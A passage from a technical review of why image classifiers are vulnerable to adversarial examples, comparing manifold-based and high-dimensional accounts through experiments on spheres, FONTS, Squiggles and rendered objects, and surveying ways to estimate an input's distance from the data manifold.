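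Melamed, who also worked on the dimpled manifold model, and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights and the L2 penalty in networks trained on similar data. With default settings, a network trained on a 25-point grid had a boundary close to the plane of the data. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding an L2 penalty of 0.005, made the boundary almost perpendicular to the plane. A five-layer network trained on seven points along a line behaved the same way. Shamir and colleagues consider this kind of perpendicular boundary a misleading picture of real ones. In these toy examples, then, low dimensionality alone doesn't keep the boundary close to the data, and the size of the weights left over from initialization determines whether the boundary stays close.

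The proofs and the plots also cover very different cases. The manifolds in the plots have codimension 1, for which the first theorem's guarantee holds with a probability of only about 6 per cent. The second theorem requires a high codimension and, at MNIST's size, a network with almost no neurons.

### Off-manifold directions that carry a signal

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights should stop mattering with enough training. The usual logistic loss never reaches zero, so the on-manifold weights keep growing while the leftover weights stay the same. In the linear example, once the on-manifold norm and the score have both reached 10, the distance to the boundary is back to 0.96. But at a score of 10 the slope of the loss is below 0.00005, and Melamed and colleagues argue that training has effectively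 stopped once scores are large. The objection holds in the limit of unlimited training, but leftover weights can still matter in a network trained for a realistic time.

Haldar and colleagues want an explanation that holds in the limit, so they change the data. Their images form several clusters, each with one label. All the clusters extend along the same k directions, but each has its own random shift, which moves it a certain distance off the shared subspace. A cluster's shift therefore helps predict its label. When training converges, the weights of each hidden neuron are a combination of training images, so they include these shifts.

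Their main theorem shows that such a network classifies new data correctly but has adversarial perturbations both along the subspace and away from it. As the gap n − k grows, the upper bound on the off-manifold perturbation tends to zero in the L∞ norm. In the L2 norm it only falls to a constant, and Haldar and colleagues describe the on-manifold bound as comparable or slightly smaller, so the theorem gives no reason to expect off-manifold attacks to be shorter in L2. The bounds behave differently in the two norms partly because spreading a vector of fixed L2 length over more coordinates makes its largest coordinate smaller.

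The conditions are hard to satisfy at realistic sizes. Even with only two clusters, one condition requires off-manifold shifts longer than about 53. Another requires the shifts to be small compared with the cluster centres, which have length √k, or 4.5 for k = 20. Both can hold only if k is in the thousands, but Haldar and colleagues' estimates of k for CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32. Their simulations, with k = 100 and shifts of length about 1 or 10, do not meet the conditions as stated but still show the predicted trends. As n rose, shorter L2 perturbations were enough to reduce accuracy to 10 per cent, and unrestricted attacks moved further off the subspace. With n fixed at 2,000, raising k made the networks more robust.

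The shifts also make it harder to tell what this result implies for the rival accounts. Such a shift is a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and it also resembles the useful low-variance direction that tilts the boundary in Tanay and Griffin's account. Haldar and colleagues have shown that off-manifold vulnerability can persist after full training, but they have shown this only for data whose off-manifold directions are informative.

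### Too few training points to fill the space

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a different argument for why codimension matters. They give each class its own manifold and require a robust classifier to be correct at every point within distance ε of it. These points form a tube around the manifold. The tube has n dimensions while the manifold has only k, so the tube is much harder to cover with training points than the manifold.

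They model adversarial training as a method that guarantees correct labels within a ball around each training point and nothing elsewhere. If the manifold is a flat square (k = 2) and the training points form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it, their bound on the share of the tube's volume inside the balls simplifies to π/n, where n is the dimension of the surrounding space. That is 3 per cent for n = 100 and 0.4 per cent for n = 784. Covering a square of side 20 with balls of radius 1 takes 225 points, but covering the tube of radius 1 around it in 502 dimensions takes at least 32,000.

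A nearest neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, avoids this problem. If two flat manifolds are parallel and a distance of 2 apart, a point that moves straight off one of them gets further from all the training points on that manifold, but their order of closeness doesn't change. The nearest training point therefore still has the right label until the moving point comes close to the other manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that in this case the idealised form of adversarial training needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest neighbour classifier for the same robustness, which is about a thousand times as many for k = 20.

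High codimension therefore doesn't make every classifier fragile. The theorems also don't establish what a network does outside the balls, where it might well extrapolate correctly. In experiments with concentric circles, networks did become steadily less robust as the codimension rose, while a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified almost all of the same adversarial examples.

On MNIST, a nearest neighbour classifier kept 78 per cent accuracy on perturbed digits that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero. However, those digits were made to fool the network. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack against nearest neighbour itself, which succeeded, although some of the altered digits had begun to look like the target class.

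### Fragility without a thin manifold

High dimension can produce adversarial examples even when the data fill the whole space, so that the codimension is zero. Suppose each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and the centres are 0.2 apart. Along the line between the centres, each class has a standard deviation of only 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018. A flat boundary halfway between the centres is 0.1 from each, or more than five standard deviations, so it misclassifies fewer than one point in ten million. Two points of the same class are typically 1.4 apart, yet a step of about 0.1 changes the label assigned to almost any point.

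Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove results of this kind for a broad range of data distributions, covering both linear classifiers and classifiers whose decision boundaries are moderately warped planes. With high probability, such a classifier is accurate, a small perturbation changes its answer, and much larger random noise doesn't. For the linear classifiers, they also prove that an attacker can find the perturbation from the gradient and reuse it on other points of the same class.

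Random noise fails to reveal the weakness because it spreads over all n directions. If the nearest boundary is flat and at distance ε, noise of length δ moves the point toward it by only about δ/√n. The probability of crossing the boundary therefore shrinks exponentially with n. This explanation holds only if there is some gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that random noise does reveal the weakness when the typical gap shrinks to zero as n grows.

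They then tested networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, a gradient attack succeeded on 90 per cent of test images. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. With perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error for 2.6 per cent of the images. With perturbations up to ten times as long, the figure was 41 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet.

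The broad pattern agrees with the theory, but the numbers don't fit a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random perturbations in 3,072 dimensions, each ten times as long as the adversarial one, should cause a misclassification for only about 3 images in 100,000. Either the attacks often missed the nearest error, or real boundaries come close to an image in many directions.

This argument removes one apparent advantage of the manifold accounts. The pockets account was meant to explain errors that are close to every image but hard to hit at random, and here such errors appear without a thin manifold. Gilmer and colleagues make a related case with experiments on high-dimensional spheres, where the errors are on the manifold itself.

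Shamir and colleagues expected training on images with added random noise to deepen the dimples much as adversarial training does, since most directions lead off the manifold. When Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks this way, even large amounts of noise did not significantly reduce vulnerability, and accuracy fell a good deal. A possible reason, based on the δ/√n argument, is that noise hardly moves an image in the one direction that matters.

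### How the predictions fare on real images

The leftover-weight theory predicts that smaller starting weights move the boundary farther away in off-manifold directions without changing its distance in on-manifold directions. Melamed and colleagues tested this with a three-layer network on MNIST digits that they had first projected onto 32 directions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger factors increased the length of successful off-manifold and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on attacks confined to the subspace. The results matched this specific prediction, but the projection forced the digits to satisfy the theory's main assumption, so the experiment doesn't establish that leftover weights cause the fragility of networks trained on unaltered images.

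The evidence on weight decay is less favourable. In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, weight decay and smaller starting weights each made the networks only slightly more robust. Their theory accounts for this, since the shifts between clusters lead training to maintain the off-manifold weights. Li and colleagues' weight-decay experiment on MNIST was inconclusive on this point.

A network that remains fragile despite ordinary weight decay isn't strong evidence against the theory. Shamir and colleagues' MNIST classifier was trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Over its 40 epochs, or about 12,000 steps, that would shrink leftover weights by just over 1 per cent. A proper test would use enough decay to remove them, then measure the network's slope in off-manifold directions.

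Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of codimension by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises n without changing the distance between any two images. Wider borders let smaller L2 perturbations fool a convolutional network, until the effect levelled off. This is the cleanest support for the dimension claim on real images, and the levelling off agrees with the theorems. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, showed the same trend under an L∞ limit.

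They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions between 64 × 64 and 320 × 320 pixels. As the resolution rose, the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed and the networks became more vulnerable. This result is harder to interpret because the attacks had an L∞ limit, under which Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity account also predicts more vulnerability at higher n. The larger images also contain fine detail that the smaller versions lack, and some of it could be non-robust features.

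Regularisation may even do harm. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines vision transformers, another type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. It argues that weight decay can make a network represent its features in fewer internal dimensions, which increases the overlap between features and may make the network easier to attack. This need not contradict the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, which concern input directions along which the data do not vary. Weight decay could both shrink the weights in those directions and increase the overlap between features, and robust accuracy alone would measure only the net effect.

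## Experiments in which the manifold is known exactly

Nobody can check for certain whether a photograph altered by an attack still lies on the data manifold, or whether its true label has changed. Experimenters can check both with computer-generated data, because they wrote the program that produces the data.

Such a program turns a list of numbers, the latent variables, into an image, much as three settings determined each photograph of the coffee cup. An attack that changes only these numbers and then redraws the image stays on the manifold, however large the changes. If a rule also determines the label, the experimenter can recompute the label after the attack and discard any apparent error where the correct label has changed. PGD needs little adaptation. It follows the gradient of the loss back through the network as usual, then through the drawing program to the latent variables.

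When the manifold is known exactly, it is possible to test directly whether leaving it causes adversarial errors. If it does, the errors should disappear when the input stays on the manifold. To test this, experimenters attack the same network twice, once on the manifold and once without that restriction, and compare the resulting errors.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues used spheres, which are among the simplest curved manifolds. They drew points uniformly from two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space, half from a sphere of radius 1 and half from a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point belongs to.

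Their attack is PGD with a different projection. After each step, it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, which puts it back on its own sphere. The altered point therefore stays on the manifold and keeps its true label, however far it moves.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In one plane through the centre, chosen to contain two of the worst errors, the network misclassified every point where the plane meets the outer sphere.

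A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Suppose that a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a single cap, like the ice around one pole of the Earth. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, and a cap of even modest area reaches almost that far. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

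Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500 this gives 0.10 if the classifier gets 1 per cent of the sphere wrong, and 0.21 if it gets one point in a million wrong. Reducing the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance.

The bound holds for any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and the measured distances were close to the bound throughout. The networks' errors were therefore almost as far away as possible given their error rates.

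The networks could have classified every point correctly, though. In one of the three designs, each neuron squares its input. This makes the decision boundary an ellipsoid, so the lengths of its 500 axes show whether any point on either sphere lies on the wrong side. With unlimited data, training found a perfect ellipsoid. With a million training points, at least 325 of the axes had the wrong length, although the estimated error rate was no more than about one in 100 billion. The deviations mostly cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can move a point along the axes where they don't. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it. After 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples, because raising the average confidence can lower the loss even if some points become misclassified.

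*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a method based on spectral features of the data gives a near-perfect, robust classifier on the spheres with a modest amount of training data. The fragility therefore comes at least partly from how networks learn the task.

### The codimension objection

A 499-dimensional sphere in a 500-dimensional space has a codimension of 1, so the only direction off the manifold is the radial one, which also separates the classes. The spheres therefore show that adversarial examples can lie on a manifold, but they don't test what happens when thousands of uninformative directions lead off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell contrast the spheres with their own experiments, in which they sampled the manifold densely and found adversarial examples off it even when the network classified the manifold itself perfectly.

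They also say the spheres are under-sampled. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are only 1.64 apart. A nearest neighbour classifier, which did well on densely sampled manifolds, therefore tends to assign outer points to the inner sphere even without an attack.

The distance of 0.18 is also less impressive than it looks. The gap between the spheres is 0.3, so an ideal boundary halfway between them is 0.15 from each. An attacker who left the manifold would therefore need only a slightly smaller perturbation. Kindermans and Staats, in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, add that these points don't represent anything a person can see or hear, so no perturbation of them counts as imperceptible.

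The effect also depends on the intrinsic dimension, n. For n below 100, the attack on the sphere found no errors after enough training, and at n = 100 the average distance was still about 0.7. The estimated intrinsic dimensions of CIFAR-10 classes, 10 to 20, are well below 100. Image manifolds are surely harder to learn than spheres, so the comparison doesn't rule out on-manifold errors on photographs, but the sphere argument gives little reason to expect them.

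Gilmer and colleagues caution that the relationship may be more complicated for real data. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1 per cent of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real convolutional network got only 0.7 per cent of the images wrong, yet its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average, so the error rate alone can't explain why they were so close. They made a second hypothetical set by cutting along a direction in which digits hardly vary. It contains only 0.01 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 0.084. As in boundary tilting, errors can be both very rare and very close without the sphere effect when the data hardly vary in some direction.

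Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, repeated the sphere task with a high codimension. Their spheres have 25 or 50 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so at least 450 directions lead off them. The ordinary classifier again made no errors on test points, and PGD, which this time did not have to stay on the sphere, again found adversarial examples.

They then trained a second network to output a point's distance from each sphere. To make training points at a known distance, they took a small step along the sphere and then a step of up to 0.14 perpendicular to it. If both steps are short compared with the sphere's radius, the length of the second step is approximately the point's distance from the sphere. This network was much more robust than the ordinary one and about as robust as an adversarially trained one, although its training included no adversarial examples.

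The improvement fits the idea that ordinary training leaves a network's behaviour off the manifold largely undetermined. The experiment doesn't test the cause claim, because Chetan and Kwatra never confined an attack to the spheres. Their two networks also differed in what they learned to predict, not only in their training points.

### Letters in a thousand typefaces

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran both kinds of attack on images whose manifold has a high codimension. Their FONTS dataset contains 28 × 28 images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so k = 6. Each image has n = 784 pixels, so the codimension is 778.

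Stutz and colleagues first attacked the pixels, using PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then searched the six transformation values for the closest undistorted picture of the same letter in the same typeface. This search almost always led back to the original image, so the distance to the manifold nearly equaled the length of the perturbation. They conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost perpendicularly.

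The experiment supports the location claim, but it can't show whether the direction claim is true, because with k = 6 and n = 784, the distance to the manifold would be about 99.6 per cent of the perturbation's length even if the perturbation were random noise.

The on-manifold attack changed the transformation values by up to 0.3 each and left the letter and typeface alone. It also produced errors. The altered images look like slightly turned or slanted letters, without the speckle of ordinary adversarial examples. These errors were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually involved a larger change in the pixels.

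The most informative experiment varied the amount of training data between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. The success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks.

Stutz and colleagues infer that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization. This is almost true by definition, because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, so it is an ordinary mistake that a search finds sooner than random sampling would. Such mistakes can still be harmful. On the spheres, 20 million random tests failed to reveal errors that the attack found close to typical points.

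The contrast between the two attacks doesn't follow from the definition. If ordinary adversarial examples came from the same mistakes as test errors, more data should have reduced both. On FONTS it reduced only test errors, which counts against applying Gilmer and colleagues' explanation to unrestricted attacks. The L∞ limit of 0.3 is large, though, and when an attack nearly always succeeds, an improvement is hard to detect. But on photographs of faces, where Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold from the data, the average perturbation size supported the same conclusion.

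If the two kinds of error are separate, training against one needn't remove the other. On FONTS, training with on-manifold adversarial examples lowered test error, especially when there were few training images. Ordinary adversarial training needed roughly twice as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the network has to learn both the letters and how to respond to noise patterns that no letter contains. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* proves that, for synthetic data, adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects errors on the manifold, which also supports the separation.

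### Squiggles

Kindermans and Staats designed a task that people can judge by eye: does a curve cross itself? Each image in their Squiggles dataset shows one curve at a resolution of 60 × 60 pixels, so n = 3,600. In the main version, the generator works as follows:

1. It draws 1,200 random numbers, which set the strength, frequency and phase of 300 sine waves.
2. It adds up the waves and computes 100 points along the resulting curve.
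3. It connects the points with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. This gives the label.
4. It scales and centres the points and draws a soft dot at each one.

The manifold has fewer dimensions than there are latent variables (1,200). The image depends on these variables only through 100 points, which have 200 coordinates in total, so k is at most 200 and the codimension is at least 3,400.

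A network trained on 66 million of these images, each seen only once, classified 98.75 per cent of new images correctly. The task isn't trivial, since the same network reached only 89.35 per cent with about 33,000 training images and 97.95 per cent with 2 million. Using so much data rules out a common explanation for adversarial examples, that the network has not seen enough of the manifold.

Kindermans and Staats also measured how difficult each image was by using PGD to change its latent variables. The smallest of nine attack sizes at which the true label changed gave an upper bound on the image's distance from the true boundary between the classes. To avoid repeating the errors of the network under study, they took the gradients from another network trained on a different type of curve. About 53 per cent of the misclassified test images were within the smallest attack size, 0.01875, of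 the boundary, compared with 6 per cent of all images. The network's ordinary mistakes were therefore mostly on borderline cases, such as curves with a tiny loop that people also find hard to spot.

They then ran the two attacks. A pixel attack with an L2 size of 0.15 reduced accuracy from 98.75 to 12.86 per cent. Spread evenly over the image, this attack would change each pixel by 0.0025, less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. It worked on both easy and difficult curves, including curves with a large, obvious loop.

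The attack on the latent variables reduced accuracy much less. At its most effective size, 0.075, accuracy was still 94.8 per cent. The errors it caused were closer to the true boundary than typical images were, though not as close as the ordinary mistakes. At larger sizes, accuracy rose again because the attack increasingly changed the true label as well and often produced curves that were easier to classify.

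In a further experiment, Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training, which they describe as inflating the manifold like a balloon. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the size of the pixel attack, so the attacked images fall well within the range of the training data. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent, and the remaining errors were again mostly near the true boundary.

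Raising the resolution to 120 × 120 pixels quadrupled n without changing the task or the bound on k. Test accuracy rose to 99.59 per cent, reducing test error by two-thirds, and the most effective on-manifold attack lowered accuracy only to 98.62 per cent. However, the network trained without noise became more vulnerable to attacks in pixel space. Stutz and colleagues found the same separation between test error and vulnerability to pixel attacks on FONTS.

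With noise training, the larger network was 96.50 per cent accurate at an attack size of 0.15 and 88.52 per cent accurate at 0.30. Kindermans and Staats regard 0.30 as the fair comparison because it keeps the average change per pixel the same, and by that standard robustness fell slightly. But a dot is about one pixel wide at either resolution, so distances between drawings grow by a factor of about 1.4 at most. If the attack size is scaled with those distances, the matching size is between 0.15 and 0.21, and the noise-trained network may not have become less robust.

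### Does leaving the manifold cause the errors?

The abstract of *When adversarial examples are excusable* reports that restricting the attack to the manifold reduced adversarial errors by 90 per cent, and that noise training reduced them by a similar amount. Three objections affect how much can be inferred about the cause from these reductions.

A latent change of 0.075 and a pixel change of 0.15 are in different units and can't be compared directly, so the on-manifold attack might simply have been weaker. The rules for drawing the curves allow a rough conversion. Moving one isolated dot by about an eighth of a pixel changes the image by 0.15, as does moving all 100 dots by about an eightieth of a pixel. A latent change of 0.075 in the most effective direction can move part of the curve by a pixel or more. Measured in pixels, the on-manifold attack could therefore change the image much more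 than the pixel attack could, yet it did far less damage, which if anything makes the result stronger.

A better reason to suspect that the on-manifold attack was too weak is that it raised the loss for the original label, and Kindermans and Staats recomputed the true label only afterwards. Such an attack can push a curve through a region of errors and across the true boundary, where the network's answer is right again. An attack designed to find disagreement between the network and the recomputed label might find more errors. The 94.8 per cent figure is therefore an upper bound on robustness along the manifold, although the attack would have to have missed a great many errors for the true figure to be as low as 12.86 per cent.

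A more serious objection is that noise training could make the network robust for reasons unrelated to the manifold. Ford and colleagues' argument about noise around a single image applies here too. If a flat decision boundary lay 0.15 from an image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 would push the image across it about 3 per cent of the time. If the boundary is flat and the network errs less often than that, no perturbation of size 0.15 can push the image across it. This argument doesn't assume a thin manifold, so the success of noise training doesn't favour the manifold account over Ford and colleagues' account.

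Noise training also worked far better here than in Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats suggest that the amount and quality of the data matter. Noise training also becomes harder as the dimension rises, for much the same reason as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's tube argument. Kindermans and Staats expect that models trained on an ImageNet-like dataset with more images and cleaner labels would still have adversarial examples, but that noise training would defend against them somewhat better.

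The last objection comes from splitting the attacks on the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Most of their power still came from the off-manifold part, even though they concentrated on meaningful parts of the drawing. Attacks on the ordinary network had spread a checkerboard pattern over much of the image. If noise training had simply moved the off-manifold directions onto an inflated manifold and made them safe, one might expect the remaining attacks to follow the original manifold more closely.

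This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because random noise would also be at least 94 per cent off-manifold when k is at most 200 and n is 3,600. Kindermans and Staats don't report how much of each attack is off-manifold, so the attacks might still lie more along the manifold than noise does. The main evidence for their claim about the cause is therefore the comparison between latent and pixel attacks on the ordinary network, which doesn't depend on noise training.

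### Rendered objects and less accurate networks

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found many more errors on a known manifold. They rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional models from 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera and 11 describe each of up to four lights, so a scene with a given object has 21 to 54 latent variables. The training and test images come from the same uniform distribution over these settings.

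Their search method, CMA-Search, needs no gradients. It starts from the settings of a correctly classified image, tries nearby settings, and moves toward those that make the network more likely to fail. It accepts only settings within the range used for training. The object stays the same, so its category can't change, but a person might not recognise it from every angle.

For an ordinary ResNet18 network, the search found errors near 71 per cent of the correctly classified images by changing the camera, with an average shift of 1.83 per cent of the available range. By changing the lights, it found errors near 42 per cent, with an average shift of 6.52 per cent. But these networks were much less accurate than the one trained on Squiggles, and their accuracy largely predicts the results.

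| Network | Accuracy on new images of the training objects | Camera search succeeds | Lighting search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeIT transformer, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeIT transformer | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |

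The less accurate networks were generally easier to fool, as Stutz and colleagues would predict. It is unsurprising that a network that misclassifies a quarter of all images also makes errors near images it classifies correctly. Madan and colleagues argue that their results call into question theories that attribute adversarial examples to differences between the training and test distributions. The results do show that errors can occur close to correctly classified images without such differences. But the search never attacked the pixels, so it can't show how much of the networks' vulnerability to ordinary attacks would disappear on the manifold.

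A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Each coordinate of a point lies between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other, so a single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. The data fill two full-dimensional boxes, so the codimension is zero. Networks with more than 99 per cent accuracy still had errors inside the boxes near almost every correctly classified point unless the training set was extremely large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions multiplied the number of training points they needed by almost 100. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million points weren't enough.

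Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions didn't help either. In 20 dimensions, where some networks did become robust, the outcome depended mainly on the starting weights. When Madan and colleagues retrained one robust network from new starting weights, the search succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with only 8 per cent when they kept the starting weights and drew new training data. The leftover-weight mechanism can't explain this, because these data vary in every direction.

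*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) applies the method to more realistic scenes, using simulated images of vehicles in urban and rural settings. Its attack changes the pixels and then projects the result back onto the manifold, which also gives the altered image's position in terms of the scene. Although the simulator's settings are known, the attack approximates the manifold from sample images, so it doesn't guarantee that the altered image lies on the true manifold, as redrawing the image from its latent variables would.

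### Why the results differ

On-manifold errors occurred in all of these datasets, so the strict form of the cause claim is false. How common they are depends on how well the network has learned the manifold, and a manifold is harder to learn when its intrinsic dimension is higher. The sphere has 499 dimensions with no structure beyond its radius, so a network can be almost perfect on random points and still have errors near most of them. The rendered scenes have at most 54 latent variables, but the networks misclassified between 18 and 42 per cent of the test images. The Squiggles manifold has a moderate dimension and the network had enough data to learn it well, and on-manifold errors were rare.

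Kindermans and Staats point to another difference. On the spheres and in FONTS, the classes lie on separate manifolds, whereas a squiggle can change smoothly from a curve that doesn't cross itself into one that does. Some squiggles are therefore hard to classify by any standard, and most of the on-manifold errors are close to that transition. Madan and colleagues also found that errors in the box data cluster near the boundary between the classes. Errors from the pixel attack on the ordinary Squiggles network don't cluster this way, which is a further reason to treat them as a different kind.

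A weaker version of the cause claim fits the evidence better, namely that when a network has learned a thin manifold well, most of the tiny perturbations that fool it work only because they leave the manifold. Squiggles supports this directly, and the FONTS results agree with it. The results on spheres don't contradict it because the spheres aren't thin, and the results on rendered objects don't contradict it because the networks hadn't learned those objects well.

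For photographs, the weaker claim depends on how well networks learn the manifold. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with 94.78 per cent accuracy, makes about four times as many test errors as the Squiggles network, but far fewer than the networks trained on rendered objects. Its on-manifold errors could therefore be considerably more common than the Squiggles network's, even if pixel attacks fool it mostly by leaving the manifold.

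## Ways to measure how far an input lies from the data manifold

No program generates photographs the way programs generate the FONTS and Squiggles images, so experimenters have to estimate the manifold of photographs from samples. Some methods estimate how far an input is from the manifold, while others estimate which directions run along it, or only how many there are. The estimates have to be very accurate to be useful for studying adversarial examples, because a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 can fool a CIFAR-10 classifier.

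### Projection onto a learned surface

The simplest measure is the distance ‖x − x′‖, where x′ is an autoencoder's reconstruction of the image x. The encoder converts x to k numbers, and the decoder converts those numbers to x′. The decoder's possible outputs, including x′, form a surface of at most k dimensions. But x′ may not be the point on that surface nearest to x, in which case ‖x − x′‖ overestimates the distance from x to the surface.

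Searching over codes can reduce this error. Gradient descent adjusts the code z to shrink ‖dec(z) − x‖, where dec is the decoder. Stutz and colleagues used this method to project adversarial examples for the FONTS dataset onto the manifold, with the true drawing program as the decoder. The search may still stop at a local minimum, so the point it finds may not be the nearest one on the manifold.

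A learned decoder adds a more serious problem, because its surface may not match the data manifold. Natural images that the decoder can't reproduce will seem to lie off the manifold. If k is too large, the decoder can also reproduce unnatural inputs, which will then seem to lie on it. With k = n, an autoencoder could copy every input and give a distance of zero. The bottleneck can also be effectively wider than k. Shamir and colleagues adapted an autoencoder whose encoder passed the decoder positional information alongside the code, so they replaced the layers responsible.

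Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that a continuous generator produces a connected set of images if its codes come from one connected region. A generator trained on handwritten 2s and 8s must therefore also produce shapes in between that are neither, and an input that looks like one of those shapes would wrongly count as on-manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, which avoids shapes in between classes, but their learned generators still produced some malformed letters.

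### Local tangent planes

Splitting a perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts requires directions as well as a distance. Shamir and colleagues get them from the autoencoder:

1. They encode the image x and decode the result to get x′.
2. They add a small number to one of the k code values and decode again. The difference from x′ is a direction along the learned surface.
3. They do the same for every other code value. The k directions together span the estimated tangent plane.
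4. They project the perturbation onto this plane.

The plane touches the learned surface at x′, but the perturbation starts at x. Shamir and colleagues assume the two images are close enough that this doesn't matter. The method also counts each code value as a full direction, even if changing it barely alters the image.

The other common method needs no decoder. For EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues found the 50 nearest neighbours of each image, subtracted the image from each neighbour, and used the span of the 50 differences as the tangent plane. They then used least squares to find the point in this plane closest to the adversarial example. Adversarial examples they had generated to lie on the manifold were closer to the plane than ordinary ones, which is a useful check on the method.

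But 50 differences will generally span 50 dimensions whatever the true value of k. If k is 10, the other 40 directions come from curvature and noise. The differences are also chords of the surface rather than tangents to it. On a circle of radius 1, the direction to a neighbour is about 3 degrees from the tangent at distance 0.1 and 30 degrees from it at distance 1. As on FONTS, a large measured distance from the plane isn't informative by itself, since a random perturbation would end up almost as far away.

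### Likelihood under a generative model

Some generative models assign a probability density to every possible image, and detectors of adversarial examples have used a low density as a sign that an image is off the manifold. But Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that such models can assign higher densities to images from a different dataset than to the images they were trained on.

An input's probability density is a poor guide to whether it resembles the data. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the all-zero image, where its natural logarithm is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample. Yet typical samples lie at a distance of about 55 from that image, and practically none land near it.

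Comparing densities is even less reliable when the data lie on a thin manifold. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) points out that comparing densities of different dimension is meaningless. Density on a k-dimensional surface is probability per unit of k-dimensional volume, so changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the density by 255 to the power k. If two images lie on surfaces of different dimension, this rescaling can reverse which has the higher density.

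Maximum-likelihood training can also fail because a model can raise the likelihood without limit by concentrating its density in an ever thinner layer around the manifold, even if the distribution within that layer is wrong. Brown and colleagues note that such a model may never learn the true distribution, even with unlimited data.

Newer models are more reproducible. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained two networks on separate sets of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and the two gave nearly identical log probabilities. But the probabilities varied considerably with image content, so a low value could equally indicate an unusual photograph or an input off the manifold.

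### Denoising and scores

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps, and they can provide a distance and a set of directions. The model learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of images with noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. The score points in the direction where this noisy density rises fastest.

Near a flat manifold with evenly spread data, the noisy density at distance r from the manifold is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²). The score therefore points straight back to the manifold and has length r/σ², which gives

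r = σ² · ‖score‖

With σ = 0.01 and a score of length 1,000, the input is 0.1 from the manifold. A denoiser gives the same distance, since adding σ² times the score to the input produces the model's best estimate of the clean image.

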